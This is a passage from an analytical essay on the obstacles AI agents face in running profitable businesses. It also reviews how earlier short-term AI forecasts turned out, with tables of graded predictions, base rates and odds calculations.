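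Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps were worse or whether people didn't notice them. This matters because better models could improve the apps but would not give people more time to try them. The study is also only indirect evidence about agents working alone, because it concerns developers who use AI, and agents would have to do the developers' share of the work too.

The researchers also built a model of why so little of the extra code reaches the public. Software passes through several stages, and people still do much of the work in the later ones, such as reviewing changes. If the output of one stage grows by a factor of A, the output of the next grows by a factor of:

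[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the one before, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human work. The values that best fit the data on autocomplete tools are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Doubling the code then raises the next stage's output by 43%, ten times as much code raises it by 59%, and unlimited code would raise it hardly any further. The gain shrinks at each later stage, so after the five steps from lines of code to releases, even unlimited code would produce only about 9% more releases.

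The model is highly simplified, as its makers say, and newer agents have beaten its predictions at several stages because they also do work other than writing code, such as preparing changes for review. This is the best reason to expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow. Optimists can add that agents can already buy attention, since Claude Fable 5.2 made all its sales through search advertisements. But the price of a click will rise if many agents bid for the same searches.

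To help find out why an agent's product doesn't sell, an experienced marketer could try to sell it while the agent tries to sell something that already sells well. If the marketer succeeds and the agent fails, the agent is bad at marketing, which a better model may fix. If the marketer can't sell the agent's product either, the product is poor or the market is already full.

### Accounts, contracts and the company that Manfred formed

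A business needs accounts with banks, payment companies and advertisers, many of which must know who their customers are. Synctera, which helps companies offer banking services, tells them to verify each customer until they have a "reasonable belief" that they know the customer's true identity. An AI agent has no passport with which to prove its identity. Some websites' terms of service also forbid automated accounts, and a contract needs a person or company against whom a court can enforce it. An agent could get around some of these rules by committing crimes, but the forecasts exclude illegal income.

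Justice Conder, the developer of ClawBank, claims that his agent Manfred overcame the biggest of these barriers. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes him as saying that Manfred "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation", which he called a first "to the company's knowledge". A post on Manfred's X account mentioned an employer identification number (EIN), which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues to businesses.

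The claim can't be true in its strongest sense. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require every applicant except a government body to name a "responsible party", defined as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that the signer must be an individual with the authority to bind the company, not someone who acts in name only. So either a person controls Manfred's company or its application was false.

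Manfred may well have filled in and submitted the forms. The blog Rentier Digital, a weak source, says that Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor, which would fit the rules. Meow, which offers banking for agents and so competes with ClawBank, says in *The One-Prompt Business* that fully automated company formation by agents "doesn't exist yet".

In Meow's service, an agent handles the research, the sign-ups and the issuing of payment cards, but the founder has to provide a social security number, a driving licence and a selfie, and then decide what the agent may do with the money. According to Crawford's *Founder Identity Verification* (2026), Meow deliberately left the identity check to a person, which also keeps the founder's personal data away from the model.

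ClawBank has since announced that two agents signed a contract with each other for a logo, according to Unchained. Conder had given them the goal of finding another legal entity and buying or selling something. The agents evidently agreed on terms, but neither was a customer with its own need for a logo.

The human behind the agent is also useful to its customers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* describes the traditional law of agency, under which an agent's acts bind the person who authorised it. A customer who pays an agent for work and gets nothing can therefore make a claim against that person. Without someone to claim against, many customers would reasonably refuse to pay in advance.

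#### Delaware's proposed AI companies

The law may change. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which builds laws and regulations into AI systems. An AIC could own property, take on debts and sue in its own name. Its one member, a person or another company, would have to supply enough capital. Beyond that, the member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if the member used it for fraud or to break the law deliberately.

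Such companies could operate only in a supervised trial and could not run banks. They would have to log their activities and tell everyone they deal with that they are part of a test. According to the law firm Fasken's article *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), individual tests would generally last no more than 24 months, and the bill is on hold until Delaware's legislature returns in January 2027.

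Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, says in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the plan has no overall system for dealing with the harm such companies could cause. In October, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked the state for documents. He fears the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*.

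Even if the bill passes, the plan would only let an agent manage a company legally. The agent would still depend on people, because each company will need a member and will still have to name a human being on the federal tax form.

#### How much access matters

Qu and colleagues point out that some model providers and cloud services accept cryptocurrency, so an agent can already pay for its own operation from a digital wallet, without a bank. Earning cryptocurrency from customers is harder, because most shoppers pay by card.

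Lack of access to accounts is probably not the main reason agents fail to make a profit. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs largely removed this obstacle by giving agents accounts in advance, and all 15 businesses still lost money. Access also matters little for Suleyman's test, which lets people help with the paperwork.

Access could matter more to an owner who wants to run thousands of agents, each with its own company. The IRS issues only one employer identification number (EIN) per responsible party per day, so one person would need 300 days to get EINs for 300 companies. The limit doesn't affect an owner who runs many shops through a single company.

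### Keeping a business going without reminders

Unlike a task, a business comes with no instructions and no end, so its manager has to notice when sales have stopped, remember old decisions and abandon bad plans without being prompted. Luna forgot its own attendance policy until staff intervened, and one of the Bottleneck Labs agents waited for more than 40 hours while its business had hardly any visitors.

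Qu and colleagues explain how errors can build up over a long run. An agent's earlier output becomes part of the input for its next step, so an agent that writes down the wrong delivery date may plan a week of work around it. Letting the agent revise its own instructions is risky too, because a change that fixes one problem can break something that used to work. They conclude that such barriers are "not resolved by scaling alone".

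Some newer evidence suggests that better models do help. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers. Some sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought. The agents could check their purchase records but were not told to, and they paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again all nine times, while the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times. The three best models made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks.

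These tasks are far shorter than running a shop for a year, so they are weak evidence about long-term management. But they suggest that better models are more likely to check their own records.

Simple software can also deal with idleness. OpenClaw, a program for running agents, wakes them on a timer so they can check their goals and act. But a timer doesn't help an agent decide what to do once it is awake. Tally, for example, never missed a session in its first two weeks but sold nothing.

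GPT-6.2 Astra may also have been right to do very little. To tell good judgment from a lack of initiative, someone could give an agent a business and all its records, choosing one that has made a steady profit for years under a human manager, and then stop prompting the agent. If the profit lasted for a year, lack of initiative would no longer be a serious obstacle. Comparing the business with a similar one that kept its human manager would show whether the market had changed.

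### The cost of running the model

An agent pays for every step it takes, including searches that find nothing useful, but customers pay only for the result. This is why the cost of running the model equaled or exceeded sales in several experiments.

Chen and colleagues measured what agents spend money on. They asked the same 12 models 76 finance questions and let the agents buy live data. Inference made up 58.4% to 99.9% of the total cost, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.2, which gave the best answers on average, spent $2.20 per question on inference and less than a cent on data. It passed 43 questions, so each passing answer cost about $3.90.

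That is cheap if the client would otherwise pay an analyst for an hour, but far too expensive for an answer that sells for $1. The study did not measure sales, so it can't show whether inference costs more than agents earn. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the service the agents used to access the models, so an independent check would be worthwhile.

A more serious problem for a business is that the agents tended to spend the most on questions they answered badly. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the available marks when every question counted equally, but 65.5% when questions were weighted by cost. All 12 models had this problem to some degree. A business that charged only for good work would absorb the cost of its most expensive attempts. It could save a lot of money if its agent learned to give up early.

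The cost per sale can stay the same or rise even while the price per token falls because, as Qu and colleagues point out, advanced agent programs such as OpenClaw use very large numbers of tokens.

Luna's shop and all 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench would have lost money even if their AI models had cost nothing to run.

### When a profitable agent has copies

Suppose an agent overcomes these problems and finds a niche that yields $10,000 a month before compute. Each agent costs $500 a month to run. These figures are invented. The first agent makes a profit of $9,500 a month, but anyone with access to the same model can start a rival. If n agents share the niche equally, each one makes:

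monthly profit per agent = $10,000 ÷ n − $500

| Agents in the niche | Monthly profit per agent | Monthly profit of all agents together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| 2 | $4,500 | $9,000 |
| 5 | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| 10 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 20 | $0 | $0 |
| 25 | −$100 | −$2,500 |

Owners keep adding agents as long as each new one makes money, until about 20 share the niche and the profit is gone. Cheaper models don't change this. If an agent cost $50 a month to run, about 200 would enter and the profit would again be zero.

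Competition between people works the same way but stops sooner, because people, unlike agents, have living costs. If everyone who might enter the niche needs at least $4,000 a month to live on, a third person would stay out, because they would get only $3,333. The first two would keep $5,000 each.

How much the first agent earns depends on how fast rivals arrive. It makes about $25,000 in its first year if one rival enters every month, but less than $900 if one enters every day, because the profit is then gone in three weeks. Copying an agent takes much less time than training an employee or opening a shop, so the faster case is plausible for purely digital products. Agents that run on the same model and receive the same instructions may also find the niche independently.

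Demirer and colleagues cite two studies of markets where AI made a product cheap to produce. Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Goldberg and Lam found that supply on a stock image marketplace grew greatly and established sellers lost business. Most of the new sellers were presumably people using AI, and agents working alone might enter a market even faster.

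#### Why some profits could last

Many companies stay profitable for decades even though rivals can imitate them, and an agent could sometimes do the same. An early entrant can collect reviews and regular customers before rivals arrive. If half of the customers in the example stayed loyal to the first agent, it would keep $5,000 of the monthly income and make a $4,500 profit. Rivals would then enter until about ten of them were sharing the other half and making no profit.

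Capital helps too, because a niche that requires $50,000 of stock is closed to anyone who can't raise that sum. An agent with exclusive data may be able to do work its rivals can't. New demand can also sustain profits for a while. If rivals' advertising brings in first-time buyers, the $10,000 grows and there is room for more than 20 agents.

These are good reasons to think that some people will make lasting profits with agents. But all of them except new demand favour a seller who has something besides the model. So an established company with customers and data is more likely to profit from good agents than a new agent with $100,000 and no reputation.

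The first niche in which an agent makes a clear and public profit will be a good test of whether an agent's advantages can survive competition. If the first agent still has a healthy margin a year after imitators arrive, its advantages are real. If the margin disappears within weeks, competition will be the main limit on what agents can earn, however capable they become.

### Which obstacles better models can remove

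| Obstacle | What better models could fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding customers | Poor products, weak advertisements, badly chosen markets | Buyers' limited attention and their distrust of unknown sellers |
| Access | Mistakes in forms and applications | Identity checks, terms of service, the need for a legal person |
| Initiative | Forgetting, idling, repeating mistakes | Very little |
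| Running costs | Wasted steps, money spent on hopeless jobs | The prices that model companies charge |
| Competition | Nothing, if every rival has the same model | The need for a brand, capital, data or new demand |

A new model can improve an agent's memory or advertisements as soon as its owner installs it, but laws and reputations change much more slowly. Delaware's trial can't begin before 2027, and a new shop needs years to build up a long record of good reviews. Rapid progress in AI is therefore a good reason to expect agents to waste less money and manage businesses more steadily, but a weaker reason to expect large profits.

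But the forecasts don't require every agent to succeed. In the example with one new rival a month, the niche would have to yield about $290,000 a month for the first agent to make Suleyman's $900,000 in a year.

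## How earlier short forecasts turned out

Short forecasts, with a deadline of about five years or less, are a better comparison for a claim with a two-year deadline than long ones are. Enough of them have come due to estimate how often they come true, although the estimate depends heavily on which ones one includes. Sceptics still cite a longer forecast against new ones. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do, and in 1985 they could not. His mistake is weak evidence about a two-year claim, because someone who looks only two years ahead can often extend a trend already visible.

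### Choosing and grading the cases

The table below contains 21 short forecasts, 19 of which have come due. Eight come from well-known people: Suleyman, Altman, Amodei, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted very fast progress. People notice such forecasts because they are bold and often remember them because they failed, so famous failures are over-represented in the table.

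To offset this, the table includes six forecasts from a survey whose questions were fixed in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 participants with what happened by the end of 2025. The six forecasts cover all the survey's questions about benchmark scores and company revenue. The table omits the other questions, about dangerous abilities and public opinion, because they have little to do with economic capability.

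Four more come from AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, graded its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Two others are posts by X users that Taylor marked as false in *2025 in AI predictions*. The last is OpenAI's forecast of its own revenue from early 2024.

A forecast counts as true if AI reached at least the stated level by the deadline, even if AI far exceeded that level, because the aim is to judge claims that AI will achieve something by a certain date. "Late" means that what was forecast happened after the deadline, and "partly" means that only some of the claim came true.

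| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full autonomy** | | | | |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | Hospitals still need radiologists | False |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Tesla had none | False |
| Suleyman, June 2023, in paraphrase | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | June 2025 | No known case | False |
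| X user, 2025 | The agent Manus can replace half of white-collar jobs | Within six months | Nothing close to it | False |
| Suleyman, December 2025, from podcast notes | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | End of 2027 | | Open |
| **Deployment** | | | | |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Coding agents sold well; effect on output unclear | Partly |
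| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Not across the industry | False |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Coding agents start to change programming; personal assistants struggle to find users | End of 2025 | Broadly right, by its own grading | True |
| Amodei, May 2025 | A one-person billion-dollar company | End of 2026 | No clear case with a few weeks left | Open |
| **Revenue** | | | | |
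| OpenAI, early 2024 | Its $2 billion run rate more than doubles | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | True, far too low |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | One company has a $100 billion run rate from AI | Mid-2026 | OpenAI was at just over $40 billion in August | False |
| Survey, for 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reach a combined run rate of $16 billion | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion | True, too low |
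| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | The leading AI company has a run rate of $18 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | True |
| **Valuation** | | | | |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | The leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Late |
| **Benchmark scores** | | | | |
| Survey, for 2025 | 1.1 on RE-Bench (machine learning research) | End of 2025 | 1.13 | True |
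| Survey, for 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | End of 2025 | 80.9% | False |
| Survey, for 2025 | 62% on Cybench (computer security) | End of 2025 | 82% | True, too low |
| Survey, for 2025 | 60% on OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 72.6% | True, too low |
| Survey, for 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40.7% | True |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | False |
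| X user, 2025 | 75% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | End of 2025 | 37.2% | False |

### What the famous forecasters said

Hinton told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, which most retellings leave out. The forecast was wrong even allowing for ten years. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses a lot of AI, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He was partly right about that, since software has become good at finding particular problems in scans. But radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, so a program can be excellent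 at reading scans without replacing them.

Musk said at a Tesla event in April 2019 that the company would "for sure" have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. He was counting cars that customers would already own, which a software update was supposed to turn into taxis but did not. Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it.

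Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, with a few hundred cars. Musk was right that the technology was close, but badly wrong about the scale and about his own company.

Suleyman's two-year deadline is the least certain entry, because Fortune and Bloomberg only paraphrased it. His book gives a longer range, and by that range the forecast could still come true.

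Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see" the first agents join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Agents did join the workforce in programming. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had run-rate revenue of over $500 million. Whether agents materially changed companies' output is harder to judge, because programmers can write more code without their companies producing much more.

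In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He did not say whose code he meant or how to measure the share. That October he said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and some companies it works with. Taylor grades it "false in the relevant sense" and argues that the number of lines is the wrong measure. The grade is fair, because a listener in March would have understood Amodei to mean programmers in general. His forecast of a one-person billion-dollar company by the end of 2026 is more precise, and it has very little time left to come true.

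### Studies of many forecasts

The best-known systematic study covers forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, not what it will earn. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the middle expert's estimate from a group.

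The dates varied widely, often by 50 years or more. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and so did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala found no visible difference between the two groups, or between them and the 15 predictions that had already failed. They also found little support for the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

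The 15 failures are weak evidence that forecasts of human-level AI are unreliable. In 2012, the only forecasts that could be graded were those whose dates had passed, and these had to be wrong because human-level AI did not yet exist. Disagreement among experts is stronger evidence, because forecasts 50 years apart can't all be accurate. Neither has much bearing on short forecasts of revenue or test scores, where forecasters get feedback within a year or two.

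The database also consists mainly of predictions by people who chose to publish a date. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of those surveyed apparently expected human-level AI to take more than 40 years. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted this survey as a single prediction. If so, the database's early entries make computer scientists as a group look more optimistic than they were.

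*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five cases in detail, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. It concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

Taylor's list is closer to the forecasts at issue here. Taylor grades 12 predictions about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025. Ten expected AI to advance quickly or become dangerous, and Taylor marks nine of those as false or mostly false and one as partly correct. One of the failed predictions, that an AI would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, had a stated probability of 60%, so a miss was quite likely.

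The other two were sceptical. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor's own prediction, that language models would still fail at one kind of simple word puzzle, was wrong. Taylor warns that the list is a convenience sample and that people who publish striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

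### What 421 forecasters got right about 2025

The survey Epoch AI analysed avoids much of this problem, because everyone answered the same questions. But its participants were unusual. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

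The group's median forecasts were almost exact on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the best score was 20 points above the forecast. Some participants thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores in computer security because these might attract unwelcome attention.

Participants who expected human-level machines before 2030 forecast the next year's test scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. Forecasting these scores accurately is therefore poor evidence that someone is right about the larger consequences of AI.

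The group's forecasts of those consequences were much less accurate. It expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. It expected the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the revenue error came from old data. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a single year, which even people who expected rapid progress did not foresee.

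### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

AI 2027 describes, period by period, how AI companies automate their own research and build systems far more capable than people. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. They wrote many measurable predictions into the story so that they could check whether events matched it.

In early 2026 they calculated a pace for each measure, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out that April, and it reached $500 billion by October. The growth took about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

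Across all the measures, the group put the pace at about 65%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the group averaged within each category first to keep computing from dominating the result. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

Results also varied a lot between measures. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The best score had been about 72%, and by mid-2025 it had risen only 2.5 points, compared with 13 in the scenario. The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace by one curve, but only 0.66 times by the curve in the group's original graph, which contained an error.

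One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a grader attributed the low score mostly to the group revising its estimate of the initial speed-up, not to slow growth since then.

AI Futures Project had regraded the scenario by August 2026, and it now puts the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, with 75% as its working figure. Some of the rise may come from a change of method, because the new grading leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including SWE-bench, where progress had been very slow. The group also reports clear misses. China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026, and public concern about AI has barely changed on the survey the group chose to track.

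If AI progresses at 65% or 75% of the forecast pace, the forecast is right about the general direction but misses every date. If the scenario has AI reaching some level in 12 months, it takes about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%. A delay of four to six months may hardly matter to a company deciding what to build, but somebody who bet on the date would lose.

The group graded its own predictions, so its grades call for some caution, although it published its estimates and gave low marks to predictions that failed. The scenario's most important prediction, that AI will outperform the best human programmers at any coding task in 2027, has not yet been settled. The measures graded so far concern test scores, computing power, company finances and the speed of research, and progress could match the forecasts on all of these while AI agents were still bad at running a shop.

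### Forecasts that were too slow

Sceptics have also made short forecasts that look badly wrong now, but fewer people collect them. Some of the best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit. In a 2022 tournament, it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6% on average and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

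A single surprise with a probability of 8.6% does not prove that the forecasting was bad, but both groups also underestimated progress on other benchmarks in the tournament. The superforecasters did worse than the experts, so their skill at predicting elections and wars evidently did not carry over to AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts in regular rounds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel. In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These people made forecasts because someone asked them to, rather than volunteering predictions to the press, which may be why they so often err in the opposite direction from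 the famous forecasters.

Kokotajlo's earlier work contains mistakes of the same kind. In 2021 he forecast the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that forecast almost entirely right. In two of the exceptions it lists, events came sooner than he predicted. AI beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the US restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than he expected. The post's writer worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027, so this is a friendly assessment. The record is still impressive for a forecast made before ChatGPT existed.

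#### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest underestimates were of AI companies' revenue. *OpenAI Passes $1 Billion Revenue Pace as Big Companies Boost AI Spending* (Efrati and Holmes, 2023) reported that the company was far ahead of the projections it had given its shareholders. By that December, its revenue run rate had reached $2 billion. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI on track to hit $2bn revenue milestone as growth rockets* (2024), OpenAI then believed it could more than double this figure in 2025. By the end of 2025, its run rate was about ten times the $2 billion figure.

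Aschenbrenner noted in his essay that OpenAI's revenue was doubling about every six months. Extending that trend put one large technology company at a $100 billion run rate from AI in mid-2026. He called the extrapolation naive but thought the result plausible. An earlier point on the same trend, $10 billion by early 2025, came true. Microsoft reported an AI run rate of $13 billion that January.

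Aschenbrenner's later revenue forecast did not come true. *How did Leo do* (2026), an assessment largely written by Claude, calls revenue his clearest miss and gives $60 billion as the best figure in March 2026. A second scorecard, titled *Situational Awareness* (2026) like the essay it assesses, finds that revenue is behind his forecast however it is counted.

Growth then sped up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate tripled in a year to over $40 billion in August. Anthropic had already passed $40 billion in May, so the two companies together were above $80 billion. Aschenbrenner's forecast may come true months late rather than years late.

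His error in the growth rate was small. OpenAI went from $2 billion in December 2023 to $40 billion in August 2026, a 20-fold increase in 32 months:

32 months ÷ log₂(20) ≈ 7.4 months per doubling

If revenue had doubled every six months instead, OpenAI would have reached about $81 billion. A six-week error in the doubling time thus produced a twofold difference in revenue in less than three years. The trend line was still closer than OpenAI's own expectation for the end of 2025. Actual revenue was $20 billion, while the trend line gives $32 billion and the company had expected something over $4 billion.

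Forecasters who relied only on comparisons with older companies would also have done badly so far, though those comparisons were a reasonable starting point. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looked for companies that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue about as fast as OpenAI hoped to, and found almost none. Outside the US, the only standout was ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which took five years. Epoch concluded that the historical record points to "probably not", but that OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year and could still reach the target if growth slowed somewhat. OpenAI has since tripled its run rate again.

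Anthropic's growth surprised the company itself as well. Metatrends' *Tracking the Singularity* (2026) reports that its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. The company had planned for at most tenfold growth in the year, or $90 billion by the end of December. If it finishes near that figure, the plan will have been right about the year's growth but wrong about how early it would come. That error still mattered, because it left Anthropic short of computing power.

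### The base rate

With so few cases, the plain share of forecasts that came true can be too extreme. Four failures out of four would imply that a fifth forecast has no chance at all. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

base rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (resolved cases + 2)

Eight of the 19 resolved forecasts in the table came true, not counting those marked "partly" or "late" as successes. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the count, gives 9 ÷ 21, or 43%.

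| Class | True | Resolved | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3 | 4 | 67% |
| Benchmark scores | 4 | 7 | 56% |
| Deployment | 1 | 3 | 40% |
| Full autonomy | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| All, including the valuation | 8 | 19 | 43% |

The overall 43% is not very informative because it depends on the mix of cases. None of the six famous forecasts that have come due is fully true, which gives a base rate of 1 ÷ 8, or about 13%. Five of the six survey forecasts are true, which gives 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. Adding more forecasts of one kind could move the overall figure almost anywhere between these two rates.

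The survey forecasts were also less bold. Each is a median, so about half the participants expected a higher number. If a group forecasts well, the actual result should exceed its median about half the time. The 56% rate for benchmarks is therefore roughly what good forecasting would produce, and it doesn't mean that half of all bold claims about benchmarks come true. The boldest benchmark claim in the table was 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, and the best model scored about half that.

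#### Why the classes may differ

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that several rich companies are trying to solve. They can train their models for it and try many times, and only one of them needs to succeed once. Forecasters can also extend the trend in past scores.

Revenue has also followed a trend, and it can grow even while products are imperfect. A tool that does 90% of a programmer's task can be well worth paying for if the programmer does the remaining 10%. Millions of such customers add up to billions of dollars, even if none of them hands over a whole job to AI.

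Deployment forecasts depend on companies changing how they work, which takes time even when the technology is ready. Vague wording is also a problem here. The only forecast in this class that came true has the weakest support, because the AI Futures Project graded its own description of how people would use agents. Excluding it would leave two forecasts in the class, neither of which came true, and lower the overall success rate from 40% to 25%.

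Full autonomy is the hardest class because the AI must do everything the job involves, including the rare and awkward parts that people overlook when they watch a demonstration. A car that needs a person once a day is a good driving aid but can't work as an unattended taxi. Hinton's, Musk's and Suleyman's forecasts all belong in this class. The one-person company forecast fits better under deployment, because a human founder can deal with whatever the AI gets wrong.

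The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described a similar pattern, in which models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Epoch AI largely agrees but points out that revenue grew faster than even the optimists expected. Both can be true if AI is already very useful to people who supervise it but much less useful on its own.

#### How little the samples can settle

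Four failures are too few to establish that forecasts of full autonomy nearly always fail. If 30% of such forecasts came true in the long run, four in a row would still fail about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and if 50% came true, this would happen about 6% of the time. Changing a single grade also shifts the success rate. It would rise from 17% to 20% if Suleyman's 2023 forecast were counted as still open, and to 33% if that forecast had come true.

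The cases are not independent either. The same people made all six survey forecasts at about the same time, and the three successful revenue forecasts all depended largely on OpenAI. One unusually good or bad year for AI could have changed half the results in the table. Most of the benchmark and revenue forecasts covered about a year or less, while Hinton's covered five, so part of the difference between classes may come from the length of the forecast.

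There is also reason to expect the autonomy rate to rise. Hinton and Musk made their forecasts before language models could use tools, and a 2016 failure in radiology is only loosely comparable to an agent that sells reports to builders in 2026. But discarding the old cases leaves only two, both failures, and a base rate of 25% based on almost no evidence.

The deployment rate will fall to 33% if no one-person billion-dollar company appears by 31 December, and rise to 50% if one does.

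## Putting a probability on a new claim

A base rate is only a starting point, because a new claim may be easier or harder than the old ones, and AI keeps improving. The adjustments involve guesswork, but writing them down lets other people see which guess they disagree with. Here are two invented claims to work through:

- The modest claim is that by the end of 2027, an agent-run online business makes a profit after compute over three months in most of ten published runs.
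- The large claim is that by the end of 2028, an agent turns $100,000 into $1 million within a year, legally and without human help, in at least four of ten published runs.

Both claims require repeated success. If the runs are independent, an agent needs a good chance in each one:

| Chance that one run succeeds | At least six of ten succeed | At least four of ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 1.3% |
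| 30% | 5% | 35% |
| 50% | 38% | 83% |
| 70% | 85% | 99% |

The length of each run also reduces the time agents have to improve. A three-month run must start by about 1 October 2027 to finish that year, and a twelve-month run by about the end of December 2027 to finish in 2028. The large claim's extra year therefore gives agents only three more months to improve before the last possible start, unless the organisers are allowed to install newer models during a run.

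### The starting odds

Both claims belong to the full autonomy class, where none of the four resolved forecasts came true and the corrected base rate is one in six, or 17%. It is easier to adjust this as odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = (1/6) ÷ (5/6) = 0.2

Each adjustment multiplies the odds. At the end, probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds).

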